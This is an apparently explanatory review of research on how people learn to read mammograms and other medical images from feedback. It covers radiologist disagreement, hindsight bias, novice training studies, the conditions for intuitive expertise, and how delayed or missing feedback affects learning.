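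Radiologists also disagree with their own earlier reports. Brady describes a 2010 study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans without knowing who had first reported them. They had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own. Both rates are high, but with only 30 scans in each group, the difference between them means little.

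Pathologists also interpret images and disagree about them, even though their examination of biopsied tissue under a microscope is supposed to settle such disputes. For *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore and colleagues asked 115 American pathologists to diagnose 60 breast biopsies each, from one slide per case, and compared their answers with the consensus of three specialists. The pathologists matched the consensus on 75% of readings overall, but the rate was 96% for invasive cancers and only 48% for atypia, in which the cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. Before discussing the cases, the three specialists had all given the same answer on only 75% of them.

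A biopsy result of "invasive cancer" is therefore a very reliable label, while a result of "atypia" depends heavily on which pathologist reads the slide. The pathologists in the study had only one slide per biopsy and could not ask a colleague, as they might at work, so their everyday diagnoses are probably more consistent.

### Was the cancer there to be seen?

Some women are diagnosed with breast cancer between one screening and the next. The radiologist may have missed a sign of these interval cancers on the last mammogram, or there may have been nothing to see.

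For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had three experienced radiologists reread mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The mammograms came from women with interval cancers and were mixed with 90 normal ones, and the radiologists did not know where any cancer had appeared. If any of the three thought an image suspicious, they were to discuss it and decide whether the woman should have had more tests. They recommended more tests in 37 (31%) of the 119 cancer cases that the researchers analysed. The researchers classed those 37 cancers as "potentially missed" and the other 82 as showing no abnormality in retrospect.

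Both groups are less clear-cut than their names suggest. At the original screening, radiologists had already discussed 23 of the 37 "potentially missed" cases and sent 15 of those women for further tests, which did not find cancer. So in many cases someone had noticed something but either dismissed it or failed to confirm it. In 42 of the 82 "no abnormality" cases, at least one of the three reviewers had initially rated the case as suspicious. Subelack and colleagues did not have the later mammograms on which doctors diagnosed the cancers, so they couldn't check whether the suspicious spot was where the cancer appeared. In some of the apparent misses, the reviewers may have flagged a harmless spot in a woman who happened to develop cancer elsewhere.

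What reviewers see in an image also depends on what they already know. Brady cites a 1993 study of earlier mammograms from women who later had breast cancer. Reviewers who did not know about the cancer saw signs of it in 41% of the mammograms. When they knew what doctors had later found, they saw signs in 75%. In a study of lung cancer screening, 90% of the cancers were visible in retrospect on earlier X-rays, in one case on an X-ray taken 53 months earlier.

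Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once you know how something turned out, that you would have predicted it. It matters in court because when an expert witness points to a tumour on an old X-ray, the jury can see it too, and may infer that the original radiologist should have seen it. Brady quotes a Wisconsin appeals court that resisted this inference: "Radiologists simply cannot detect all abnormalities on all x-rays".

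Even a reviewer with no bias has an easier task than the original reader, because the reviewer knows where to look. Suppose a mammogram has 100 separate places where a lesion could be, and one lesion differs from normal tissue with a d′ of 2. A radiologist who wants false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy women must require very strong evidence at each place, and will mark this lesion only about 14% of the time. A reviewer who judges only the lesion's location can keep the same false-alarm rate while accepting much weaker evidence, and will call the lesion abnormal about 76% of the time. Real breast tissue doesn't divide into 100 independent places, but the calculation shows how a lesion can be obvious once someone points to it and still be very hard to find.

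For this reason, Chotai and colleagues go too far when they call missed cancers "true perceptual errors" because they are visible on earlier images. They report that nearly half of missed breast cancers are visible on such images. A fairer test is whether other radiologists find the cancer when they read the earlier image among normal ones, without any hint.

### Whose answer should a trainee learn?

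Anyone who trains readers by feedback has to decide what counts as the right answer, and the easiest choice is an expert's opinion. American screening programmes detect 84.1% of cancers and wrongly flag 9.6% of normal images. An expert with the same accuracy would give the wrong answer for about 13% of the images in a training set that was half cancers and half normal images.

Asking more experts helps if their mistakes are independent. The majority verdict of three such teachers would then be wrong for only about 5% of the images. But readers tend to make mistakes on the same images. Siviengphanom, Brennan and colleagues (2024), in *A Machine Learning Model Based on Global Mammographic Radiomic Features*, analysed how 137 trainee radiologists in Australia and New Zealand had read 280 normal mammograms. Measurements of the texture and brightness of a whole image could distinguish the quarter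 that trainees misread most often from the quarter they misread least often, with an AUC of 0.75. If experts also share mistakes, a majority vote will preserve them, mainly on the subtle cases that a trainee most needs to learn.

Biopsies and follow-up give better labels. Akwo and colleagues used biopsies to confirm the cancers in their test set. Healthy women don't normally have biopsies, so for the normal images they relied on at least two expert radiologists and on clear mammograms two to four years later. Siviengphanom and colleagues confirmed their normal images similarly. This probably catches most hidden cancers, but if it leaves out normal images that the experts found suspicious, the test set will be easier to read than the images radiologists see at work.

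Interval cancers are the hardest cases to label. If a trainer marks them all "abnormal", trainees will often be told they were wrong about an image in which three experienced radiologists, after discussion, saw no reason for further tests. If the trainer marks them "normal", trainees will learn to ignore any faint texture that does distinguish these women from healthy ones. Leaving them out avoids both problems but makes the training set easier than clinical work. Radiologists at work rarely face this choice, because they learn the outcome months or years later, if at all.

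## Can beginners learn to read medical images from right-or-wrong feedback alone?

Beginners can learn to recognise some visible breast cancers from right-or-wrong feedback alone, but there is only weak evidence that they can learn the gist of abnormality this way. Several research groups have asked people with no medical training to judge medical images and told them the right answer immediately. Some of these learners also saw a slideshow about the disease beforehand, and some saw an arrow pointing to the relevant organ after each answer, so right-or-wrong feedback alone can't explain those learners' progress.

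### Nine sessions of "correct" and "incorrect"

Raat and colleagues ran the strictest test. Fifteen adults completed it and four dropped out. Participants first watched a video explaining what a mammogram is and what the task was. In each of nine sessions, held one to three days apart, they rated 720 mammograms from 0 to 100, with anything above 50 counting as "abnormal". After each rating, the screen showed whether they were right and whether the breast was normal or abnormal.

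Of the 720 mammograms in a session, 288 were normal, 108 showed an obvious cancer and 108 a subtle one. The other 216 came from women with cancer but showed no lesion. They were images of the opposite breast, or of a breast one to six years before a cancer became visible in it. Learners could look at each image for up to 2.5 seconds at first, but the program shortened this limit to as little as half a second as they improved.

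Everyone rated the same 200 test mammograms before training, immediately after it, and 7 to 10 days later. They saw each image for half a second and got no feedback. None of these images appeared in the training.

| | Before training | After training | About a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 0.274 | 0.378 | 0.255 |
| Criterion, c (lower means readier to say "abnormal") | −0.038 | −0.356 | −0.284 |
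| AUC | 0.582 | 0.589 | 0.568 |

The gain in d′ would raise an unbiased observer's accuracy from about 55% to 57%. It was not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce differences this large between the three tests about 8% of the time. But 12 of the 15 people had a higher d′ after training, which would be unusual if nobody had learned anything.

The AUC rose by only 0.007, and only nine people improved on it. If the bell curves for normal and abnormal images were equally wide, the rise in d′ should have raised the AUC by about 0.03. Raat and colleagues calculated d′ from a single cut-off, a rating of 50, so it is independent of the criterion only if the curves are equally wide. They preferred d′ because they had told participants to treat 50 as the dividing line. But participants' use of that line changed a good deal during training, which may account for some of the gain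 in d′.

The clearest effect of the training was that 14 of the 15 people became more willing to say "abnormal". Raat and colleagues suggest that missing a cancer bothered learners more than raising a false alarm. A simpler explanation is that the feedback may mainly have taught people how common abnormal images were, since these made up 60% of the training images. Someone who called every image abnormal would have been right 60% of the time, more often than an unbiased observer with a d′ of 0.378.

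### Learners and non-learners

Raat and colleagues then looked at how each person's d′ changed over the nine training sessions. It tended to rise for nine people, whom they called "learners", and to fall for six. They analysed the learners separately and found that their d′ on the test images rose by 0.21. This increase was statistically significant, but most of it was gone a week later. The paper's conclusion that people can learn the gist of abnormality from feedback depends mainly on these nine people.

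Raat and colleagues chose the learners by their training scores and measured their improvement on separate tests. This avoids the circularity of selecting people because they improved and then reporting that improvement. They also simulated 1,000 groups of 15 people who answered at random, and split each group in the same way. The simulated "learners" improved by an average of only 0.001, so the split does not create an improvement from guessing alone.

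The simulation doesn't account for people having good and bad days. Participants took the second test in the same sitting as their last training session. Someone who was alert that day would probably have done well on both, which would have raised their test score and made their training scores slope upwards. Someone who was tired or had lost interest would have done badly on both. The two groups could therefore have differed on the test even if the training had taught nobody anything. The split itself isn't evidence of two kinds of people either, because 15 coin tosses give nine or more heads about 30% of the time. Classifying people by their first eight sessions and testing them on another day would have been more convincing.

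After training, the learners had a d′ of 0.57 on the test images with no visible lesion. Raat and colleagues call this remarkably similar to the 0.59 that radiologists achieved on the opposite breast. But half of these test images were early mammograms, on which radiologists had scored only about 0.2, so radiologists might score about 0.4 on the mixture. Nine hours of training is unlikely to have made novices better than radiologists.

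The learners were also above chance on these images before any training. Raat and colleagues think the learners may have started out more sensitive to irregular textures. Another possible reason is that the early mammograms came from a collection in York and the normal ones from a different database, so people may have noticed a difference between the collections that had nothing to do with cancer.

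For comparison, Raat and colleagues ran the mammograms through a neural network, published in 2019, that detects breast cancer. Its basic version did no better than chance on the test images with no visible lesion (an AUC of 0.505), and they concluded that people can learn a signal that state-of-the-art networks struggle to detect. But a second version, which also examined small patches of each image, had an AUC of 0.683. The learners' d′ of 0.57 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66, so the second version did at least as well as they did, even though they had been selected for improving. The comparison is now out of date, since commercial systems can pick out some future patients years before diagnosis.

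The learners' average ratings agreed more closely with the network's scores after training than before, with the correlation rising from 0.20 to 0.32 for the better version. This suggests that they learned more than the quirks of one set of images, but the rise is small enough to be due to chance.

### Visible cancers

Feedback alone worked much better in an experiment by Hegdé (2020), reported in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*. Hegdé uses "deep learning" to describe people learning from examples and answers, without being told which features matter. The term normally means training a many-layered neural network in a similar way, on labelled examples, but this experiment involved no such network.

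Fourteen people with no medical training looked at one mammogram at a time, for as long as they liked, and said whether it showed cancer. They heard a sound only if they were right. The cancers appeared as calcifications or masses, which Hegdé describes as among the easiest signs to recognise. Each of the other mammograms contained a suspicious area that had led doctors to call the woman back but turned out to be harmless, so noticing something suspicious wasn't enough to identify cancer.

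Each person trained until they had a d′ of at least 1.35 (equivalent to 75% hits and 25% false alarms) in three consecutive blocks of 48 mammograms on the same day. This took an average of 24.7 blocks, or about 1,190 mammograms (range 576 to 1,872). Raat and colleagues give the average as about 600 cases, which is roughly the number of breasts, counting repeats, since each breast appeared in two views.

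The trainees then judged 48 mammograms that Hegdé had kept out of the training, and every trainee had improved significantly. Raat and colleagues put the trainees' final d′ at 2.5, which would mean judging about 89% of the images correctly if they favored neither answer. Raat and colleagues attribute the large difference between this result and their own to Hegdé's easier images and unlimited viewing time.

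All 14 people reached the target partly because the training didn't stop until they did. Three others left this experiment before reaching it. Hegdé also doesn't say whether the training excluded the second view of the breasts used in the test. If it didn't, some of the "new" mammograms showed breasts that the trainees had already seen from another angle.

Hegdé's recordings of the trainees' eye movements suggest how they learned. Before training, they examined whatever stood out most, such as dense tissue, which often wasn't cancer. Afterwards they tended to look at the lesion just before answering. Three of them also had to click on the cancer, and their clicks moved closer to it with training, even though nobody had shown them where any of the cancers were.

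Pigeons can learn part of this task without any words. In 2015 Richard Levenson and colleagues rewarded pigeons with food for correct choices, and the birds learned to recognise calcifications in small patches of mammograms. But according to Raat and colleagues, the birds couldn't learn to tell suspicious masses from harmless ones, or detect cancer before a lesion was visible. Hegdé's trainees did about as well with masses as with calcifications. They may see such shapes better than pigeons do, but they also knew what they were looking for, because anyone told that an image may show cancer already has some idea of a lump. The pigeons show that words aren't necessary for learning one visible sign, but words may still help people who understand them.

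### An arrow pointing to the appendix

Knowing where to look seems to matter more when the relevant part of the image is hard to find. In *Perceptual Learning of Appendicitis Diagnosis in Radiological Images*, Johnston, Ji and colleagues (2020) trained students to recognise appendicitis in single slices from abdominal CT scans. The students first watched a ten-minute slideshow on where the appendix is and what appendicitis looks like. Over five sessions of 20 to 25 minutes, they then judged 160 images five times each. In one study, the feedback included an arrow pointing to the appendix. In another, the students learned only whether they had been right.

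| Feedback after each answer | Number of students | d′ on trained images | d′ on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, with an arrow | 49 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| Right or wrong only | 14 | 0.33 | 0.52 (not significantly above 0) |

The students who saw the arrow learned much more about the trained images, and what they learned carried over fully to new ones. They also did better than chance on upside-down or reversed images, although perceptual learning often transfers much less. Johnston and colleagues think the variety of the training images explains this transfer.

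The evidence that right-or-wrong feedback failed on new images is weaker. With only 14 students and 40 test images, a d′ of 0.52 could reflect real learning, and the gap between 0.52 and 1.18 could be due to chance. The two groups also came from separate studies, so students were not randomly assigned between them. Both groups also saw the slideshow, so neither learned from feedback alone.

*Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues, 2023) summarises the appendicitis result as 80% accuracy on new images. That figure is too high for the students, whose d′ of 1.18 corresponds to about 72% accuracy if their responses were unbiased. Six members of the researchers' laboratory, who were used to perceptual experiments but not to CT scans, reached a d′ of 2.07, or about 85%. Practising radiologists got over 90%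 right.

Johnston and colleagues attribute the arrow's benefit to the amount of irrelevant material in a CT slice. A student who hears "wrong" doesn't know whether they misjudged the appendix or were looking at a piece of bowel. Chick sexers had a similar problem when they weren't sure they had exposed the bead. Hegdé's trainees found the cancers for themselves, but calcifications and masses look different from the tissue around them.

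An experiment on two kinds of breast lesion supports this explanation. In *Visual perceptual learning of mammographic lesions* (Frank, 2020), researchers trained 72 college-age people to find either calcifications, which look like a cluster of white specks, or distortions, in which lines of tissue radiate from a point. For each kind of lesion, 12 people got no feedback, 12 learned only whether they were right, and 12 also saw where the lesion was. Right-or-wrong feedback was enough for people to improve at finding calcifications. For distortions, which are more complex, only the people who also saw the location improved.

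Even here, the right-or-wrong group was taught some cues. Frank, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *A behavioral training protocol using visual perceptual learning*, reproduce an experienced radiologist's slides illustrating the lesions and a script comparing distortions to the spokes of a wheel. They consider this instruction critical to the experiment's success. A verbal description and right-or-wrong feedback together were apparently not enough for learners to find distortions.

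In a second experiment, Hegdé gave 11 trainees more help by showing them each mammogram again after they answered, with the suspicious area outlined. They needed an average of 14.9 blocks, compared with 24.7 for the first group, and reached a higher d′. But they also used a much sharper screen, which could have produced the improvement. In a third experiment, four people saw the outline and read the diagnosis. They also learned faster than the first group, but Hegdé's figures for them can't all be correct, because an average of 10 blocks is impossible with a median of 10.5 and a range of 9 to 22.

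Many other studies of beginners have used feedback that shows where the abnormality is. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, people saw where the tumour was after each answer. They started at chance, improved over four days and could apply what they had learned to new X-rays.

In one experiment in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, novices reached about 90% accuracy after two sessions, compared with 94% for experts. Researchers disagree about what feedback the novices received. Johnston and colleagues describe it as right-or-wrong only, and think this was enough because a hip joint is easy to find. But Marris, Perfors and colleagues (2023) write in *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* that arrows also marked the fracture. Three of them had worked on the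 hip study, so they are probably right, in which case the result is not evidence that beginners can learn from right-or-wrong feedback alone.

### Training that adapts to the learner

An adaptive program chooses each image according to how the learner is doing, whereas the sessions described so far gave everyone much the same mix. Sally Krasne and colleagues developed one to teach medical students to recognise disease in microscope slides of skin. DiGirolamo and colleagues, whose group included Krasne, explain that after each answer the program updates the priority of every category based on the learner's accuracy and speed, and on how long ago the category last appeared. At least three other images must come between two from the same category. The program stops showing a category once the learner gets it right three times in a row, quickly enough. First- and second-year students improved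 their accuracy by about 13% in roughly 17 minutes.

DiGirolamo and colleagues gave this program to 20 undergraduates with no medical training. The students sorted slides into normal skin and four kinds of disease. After each answer they saw the right category, and the program highlighted the diseased area if there was one. They took 45 minutes on average and saw about 315 slides.

By the end, every student had met the standard for mastery in all five categories, but they got only 42% of new slides right, compared with 20% for guessing. The standard was three correct answers in a row, which a learner who is right 40% of the time will meet by luck fairly often.

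The students then saw each slide for half a second, followed by a scrambled image that interrupted processing. They told normal from diseased skin with a d′ of 1.06, and with a d′ of 1.03 on slides they had not seen before. After each answer, they said whether they had known or guessed. Their d′ was 1.44 when they said they knew, and still 0.68 when they said they were guessing. When they correctly called a slide abnormal, they named the right disease 35% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

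People can therefore make better-than-chance judgements that feel like guesses, much as some experts report. DiGirolamo and colleagues interpret the "guesses" as a sign of an unconscious global signal, but they might equally be ordinary judgements made with little confidence. We also can't tell how much of the ability came from training, because nobody took the half-second test beforehand and there was no untrained group. Diseased skin may look different enough from healthy skin for people to do better than chance without training.

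Students who mastered the normal slides soonest were later best at detecting disease when they said they knew the answer. How quickly they mastered the diseased slides made no detectable difference. These results bear on the older idea that readers compare an image with a mental template of a normal one, and DiGirolamo and colleagues suggest that training should concentrate on what normal tissue looks like. They didn't test that suggestion by giving some students more normal slides than others, and fast learners might just be better at the whole task.

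### Describing the features

An arrow shows learners where to look but doesn't describe the features they should look for. Marris and colleagues tested whether such a description would help as well. Their novices graded the amount of fat in a liver from ultrasound images, on a scale from 1 (normal) to 7 (severe). No objective measure was available, so the right answer was the average grade given by five experts.

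Marris and colleagues randomly assigned 200 people to four groups, and each group trained on the same 90 livers in a single session. After each answer, two groups saw only the correct grade. The other two also saw arrows, circles and short descriptions of features the experts said they used, such as how bright the lines around the blood vessels were. In each pair, one group learned the task in steps, starting with one feature and adding the others later.

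All the groups improved, and neither the descriptions nor the steps made a detectable difference. After training, people's grades were off by an average of 1.45 points, compared with 0.75 for the experts. In an earlier experiment that gave only the correct grade as feedback, the error fell to about 1.2 after 400 practice trials over four sessions, mostly in the first session.

Descriptions worked so well for chick sexing because a single contrast separates most male chicks from most females. They didn't work for livers because none of the three liver features is enough to assign a grade, and each varies gradually. The meaning of a feature also changes from one image to the next. The experts explained afterwards that they might notice the ultrasound machine had been set to make everything too bright, and then discount brightness as a sign of fat. A novice who knows only that brighter tissue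 means more fat can't make that correction.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to directly comparing feedback alone with cue instruction. Among the people who didn't learn in steps, 48 saw only the correct grades and 50 also saw the descriptions. Everyone saw four example livers of different grades before starting, so even the 48 had a little help. A small benefit from the descriptions could also have gone unnoticed in a single session.

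The results for appendicitis and distortions suggest that information about location can help a lot. They don't show how much a description adds, because every participant had one.

### Forgetting and differences between people

How long the learning lasts may also depend on the feedback. In the experiment with 72 people, only those who had seen the location of each lesion still showed an improvement six months later. This was true even for calcifications, which others had learned to find with right-or-wrong feedback. Raat and colleagues' trainees had returned to their starting level within 10 days. Hegdé, Johnston and DiGirolamo and their colleagues didn't retest people after a long break.

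Raat and colleagues argue that people would have remembered a simple rule, so the forgetting suggests that their trainees' visual systems had adapted to the texture of mammograms. They point out that radiologists' first impressions also seem to depend on recent practice. But a gain that was partly luck would also disappear at the next test. Perceptual learning is also lasting by definition, so an improvement that vanishes within 10 days hardly qualifies.

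People also learn at very different rates. Among the trainees who stayed in Hegdé's study, the slowest needed more than three times as many mammograms as the fastest. In the hip study, the five best novices approached the experts' accuracy within an hour. Raat and colleagues cite research on seven visual and auditory tasks in which stable differences between people accounted for about 37% of the variation in learning rates, almost as much as differences between the tasks did.

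A fixed-length course will end too early for some people, and one that runs until everyone reaches a target can't show whether the slowest would have reached it in a reasonable time. Raat and colleagues can't say whether their six non-learners lacked the ability or just needed more sessions. They suggest training people to a set standard, as Hegdé did, but that would answer the question only if the researchers also tracked people who gave up.

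## Under what conditions does feedback produce accurate judgement?

Feedback can teach people to judge accurately only if what they are judging contains reliable clues to the answer and they get enough practice to learn those clues. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who began with opposing views of expert intuition, agreed on these two conditions in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

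### How two opponents came to agree

Klein studied commanders of firefighting crews and admired their judgement. He expected them to compare just two plans, but they usually thought of only one, imagined how it would work out, and used it unless they saw a problem. They had learned from more than ten years of fighting fires to recognise what kind of situation they were in.

Kahneman learned to distrust intuition in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt he knew each candidate and could tell how well they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. He named this the illusion of validity.

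Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about a great deal, but found that they had been studying different kinds of work. There are usually signs that a burning building is about to collapse, and a fire commander soon finds out whether it does. A trader has no comparable signs of where a share price is heading, because buyers would already have acted on any public information that predicted it. Kahneman and Klein found that their sharpest remaining differences were emotional. Kahneman still enjoyed seeing overconfident pseudo-experts exposed, while Klein still enjoyed hearing about formal procedures that failed.

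The clues don't have to be certain, and the person using them doesn't have to know what they are. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a range of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then used the signs to teach new nurses.

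The second condition is enough practice with good feedback, which formal training doesn't guarantee. In *The Nature of Expertise in Radiology*, Nodine and Mello-Thoms (2000) report that doctors finishing their radiology training read screening mammograms much less accurately than the average American radiologist. Nodine and Mello-Thoms attribute expertise largely to reading huge numbers of cases.

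Poor performance by experts does not prove that a task lacks the usable clues required by the first condition. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, political experts made long-term forecasts no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that such events are unpredictable. But Biederman failed for years with his pictures of chicks even though a good clue existed. To show that a task has no usable clues, one would have to rule out clues that experts have overlooked.

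### Which professions have real experts?

Shanteau (1992) had already noticed that researchers reached different conclusions about experts because they studied different fields. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking had looked at fields such as physics. Kahneman and Klein reproduce the lists he drew up:

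| Evidence of real expertise | Poor performance despite experience | Some of each |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, grain inspectors, soil judges, photo interpreters, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

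Experts tend to judge accurately when outcomes are predictable, they get plenty of practice and good feedback, and what they are judging doesn't change while they look at it. Chick sexers would clearly belong in this group, along with livestock judges and grain inspectors.

Physicians appear in the third column because they are good at some parts of their job and not others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Radiologists recognise many visible cancers, but do barely better than chance when they glimpse mammograms taken years before a cancer appears. Confidence is a poor guide to which judgements are skilled, because a lucky guess can feel the same as a skilled judgement.

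People also have trouble using weak clues consistently. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg looked at 29 clinicians who used personality-test profiles to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. On new patients, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because they applied the same weights every time. Radiologists' first impressions of the same image are similarly inconsistent. More feedback might help someone learn a weak clue, but it wouldn't necessarily make them apply it consistently.

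### The doctor who was always right about typhoid

In the early twentieth century, a doctor at a New York hospital gave patients typhoid by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients. He became known for diagnosing the disease before anyone else could, because the patients he said would develop it did.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story, from the medical writer Lewis Thomas, to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, in which feedback is missing, poor or misleading. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it is clear which judgement it refers to. The doctor had plenty of accurate feedback about who fell ill, but it misled him because his examination had caused the illness it was supposed to detect.

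Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, quotes Hogarth's contrast between weather forecasters and emergency room doctors. Forecasters soon find out whether it rained, while the doctors' feedback is absent or biased, presumably because many patients leave and the doctors never hear what happened to them.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) later made the definition more precise in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* by comparing the cases a person learns from with the cases the person must later judge. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. In a wicked environment, more experience may not help.

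Feedback can mislead a manager who hires people using a test. The manager never sees how applicants with low scores would have performed, because they weren't hired. If new employees also get excellent mentors, they may do well for reasons unrelated to the test. And if the local university lowers its standards, the manager's past experience may no longer apply to new applicants. A training course can go wrong in the same way if cancers are far more common in it than in the clinic, because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

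### When feedback comes a few seconds late

Even accurate and complete feedback may teach less if it arrives late. In Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003), *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, people sorted striped patches that varied in the width and tilt of their stripes. Some people could use a simple rule, such as separating wide stripes from narrow ones. For others, the right answer depended on a combination of width and tilt that is hard to put into words.

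Participants received feedback on their answers after half a second, or after 2.5, 5 or 10 seconds. The delay made no difference to those who could use a simple rule. *A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning* (Valentin, Maddox and Ashby, 2014) reports that participants whose categories were hard to put into words learned well with the half-second delay but showed no sign of learning with the longer ones. Many of them fell back on simple rules that didn't fit the categories.

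Ashby and colleagues explain this by proposing that people have two learning systems. One tests rules that people can state and hold in memory until feedback arrives. The other gradually links what a person sees to a response. It relies on a burst of dopamine after a correct answer, and the burst must arrive before the trace of the image fades from the relevant brain cells. Valentin and colleagues built a model of this process to explain why learning was best when feedback was delayed by half a second, and slightly worse with no delay or a full second.

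Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012), in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, tested this explanation by changing what people saw while they waited for feedback. In their first experiment, 130 students sorted 320 striped patches into four categories and got feedback after half a second or five seconds, with another striped patch shown during the wait. Of the 32 students who had hard-to-state categories and delayed feedback, 16 ended up no better than chance, compared with 4 of the 30 who had the same kind of categories and quick feedback. The delay may also have hurt students with easily stated rules, since 10 of 34 failed to learn with it and 4 of 34 without it. But among students who learned, the delay clearly harmed only those with hard-to-state categories.

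In the second experiment, a fixed pattern of diagonal lines filled the wait, and the delay no longer caused special difficulty with hard-to-state categories. The pattern shouldn't matter if the problem is simply a fading trace in the brain. Dunn and colleagues suggest that a second striped patch interferes with people's memory of the first. Valentin and colleagues reply that delay still reduced accuracy by about 10 percentage points in the second experiment, compared with 20 in the first, and that the plainer pattern may have let people memorise images deliberately. The first experiment is closer to the situation of a radiologist, who sees many other mammograms while waiting for an answer.

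Other experiments gave feedback in batches. Smith, Boomer and colleagues (2014), in *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning*, found that this eliminated learning of categories that are hard to put into words but left rule learning intact. Critics replied that the rule task used one feature and the other task used two, so batching might have hurt the harder task. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, tested both explanations with 600 images per person. The table gives accuracy on the last 100 images, excluding people who hadn't learned.

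| Images | What determined the category | Feedback after every answer | Feedback after every six answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles of dots | One feature | 85% | 84% |
| Rectangles of dots | A hard-to-state combination | 82% | 71% |
| Lines | A rule with two features, such as "short and upright" | 82% | 74% |
| Rectangles of dots | A rule with two features | 76% | 72% |
| Rectangles of dots | A hard-to-state combination, matched to the two-feature rule | 84% | 70% |

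The results don't fit either theory easily. With lines, delayed feedback harmed people who could have used a rule, which supports the critics. With dots, it harmed such people much less than it harmed those who had to learn the hard-to-state combination, even though both tasks used two features. Edmunds and colleagues got the result with dots twice.

Participants who received feedback in batches also got less information. After six answers, they heard a high tone for each correct answer and then a low tone for each wrong one, so they knew how many they had got right but not which. A score of six out of six can help someone confirm a simple rule, but learning a subtle combination requires knowing which image was misjudged. The experiment therefore shows the effect of losing that information as well as the effect of waiting.

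Researchers still disagree about whether people learn categories through two separate systems. Ell, Ing and Maddox (2009), in *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning*, found that delayed feedback can harm rule learning too if the task puts a heavy load on memory. Research summarised in *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* (2026) suggests that immediate and delayed feedback rely on partly different brain systems but also share mechanisms. Ashby (2026), in *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding*, maintains that no single system can explain all the evidence. On either view, prompt feedback on each image is the safer choice when the distinction is hard to describe.

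### The cancers a radiologist never hears about

A screening radiologist usually learns what happened to the women called back for tests, but hears about few of the missed cancers. Hiring managers have the same problem. Suppose two radiologists each screen 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer. They are equally good at telling cancers from normal images, with a d′ of about 2.1, but one requires more evidence before recalling a woman. Suppose also that each eventually learns of one in five of the cancers they missed.

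| | Readier to recall | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers recalled | 40 | 30 |
| Cancers missed | 10 | 20 |
| Healthy women recalled | 995 | 299 |
| Missed cancers the radiologist hears about | 2 | 4 |
| True share of cancers found | 80% | 60% |
| Share found, as far as the radiologist knows | 95% | 88% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 3.9% | 9.1% |

Both radiologists seem to find a much larger share of cancers than they do. The stricter one misses twice as many, but the gap between their detection rates looks like 7 percentage points instead of 20. The stricter radiologist's recalls are also correct more than twice as often, which might look like greater skill. If neither heard about any misses, both would seem to have found every cancer.

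The missing outcomes could also lead radiologists to miss more cancers. The first radiologist hears about 995 false alarms and only two misses, so trying to correct these known errors may mean recalling fewer women. The arithmetic doesn't prove that radiologists respond this way. But a radiologist who always dismisses a certain kind of faint shadow will recall none of the women who have it, and so may never learn that it can be cancer.

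### Audits and test sets

An audit can recover some of the missing outcomes. In the United States, federal rules require mammography clinics to compare positive mammograms with biopsy results at least once a year, so a radiologist may wait months to learn how they are doing. If the audit reports only totals, it doesn't show which images the radiologist misjudged, which was also the problem with the batches of tones. Kahneman remained confident despite seeing similar statistics. An audit that brings back the images of missed cancers is more useful, but the radiologist already knows the answer when reviewing them and so can't use them to test a fresh judgement.

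Online test sets can show radiologists the correct answers as soon as they finish. One set on BREAST, an Australian training platform, contains 60 mammogram cases from women with dense breasts, 20 of them with cancer. Biopsies confirmed the cancers, and clear screening results two years later confirmed the normal cases. At a rate of 5 cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist would have to screen about 4,000 women to see 20 cancers.

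Tao, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *Radiomic analysis of cohort-specific diagnostic errors in reading dense mammograms*, used the set to find out which mistakes radiologists share. Twenty radiologists from China and 16 from Australia read it. The researchers trained a program to predict, from measurements such as texture, where each group would most often misread the images. For normal areas that radiologists mistook for cancer, the program's AUC was 0.83 to 0.86 in the Chinese group and 0.65 to 0.75 in the Australian group. It was much worse at predicting which cancers they would miss, with an AUC of about 0.67 in the Chinese group and 0.51 to 0.60 in the Australian group, perhaps because the set contains only 21 lesions.

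Such a program could help a trainer choose practice images that a particular group tends to get wrong. Tao and colleagues didn't train anyone this way, so their results show where radiologists make mistakes but not whether practice on a test set corrects those mistakes. Hegdé's beginners learned from immediate answers to recognise visible cancers, but experienced radiologists may have less to gain.

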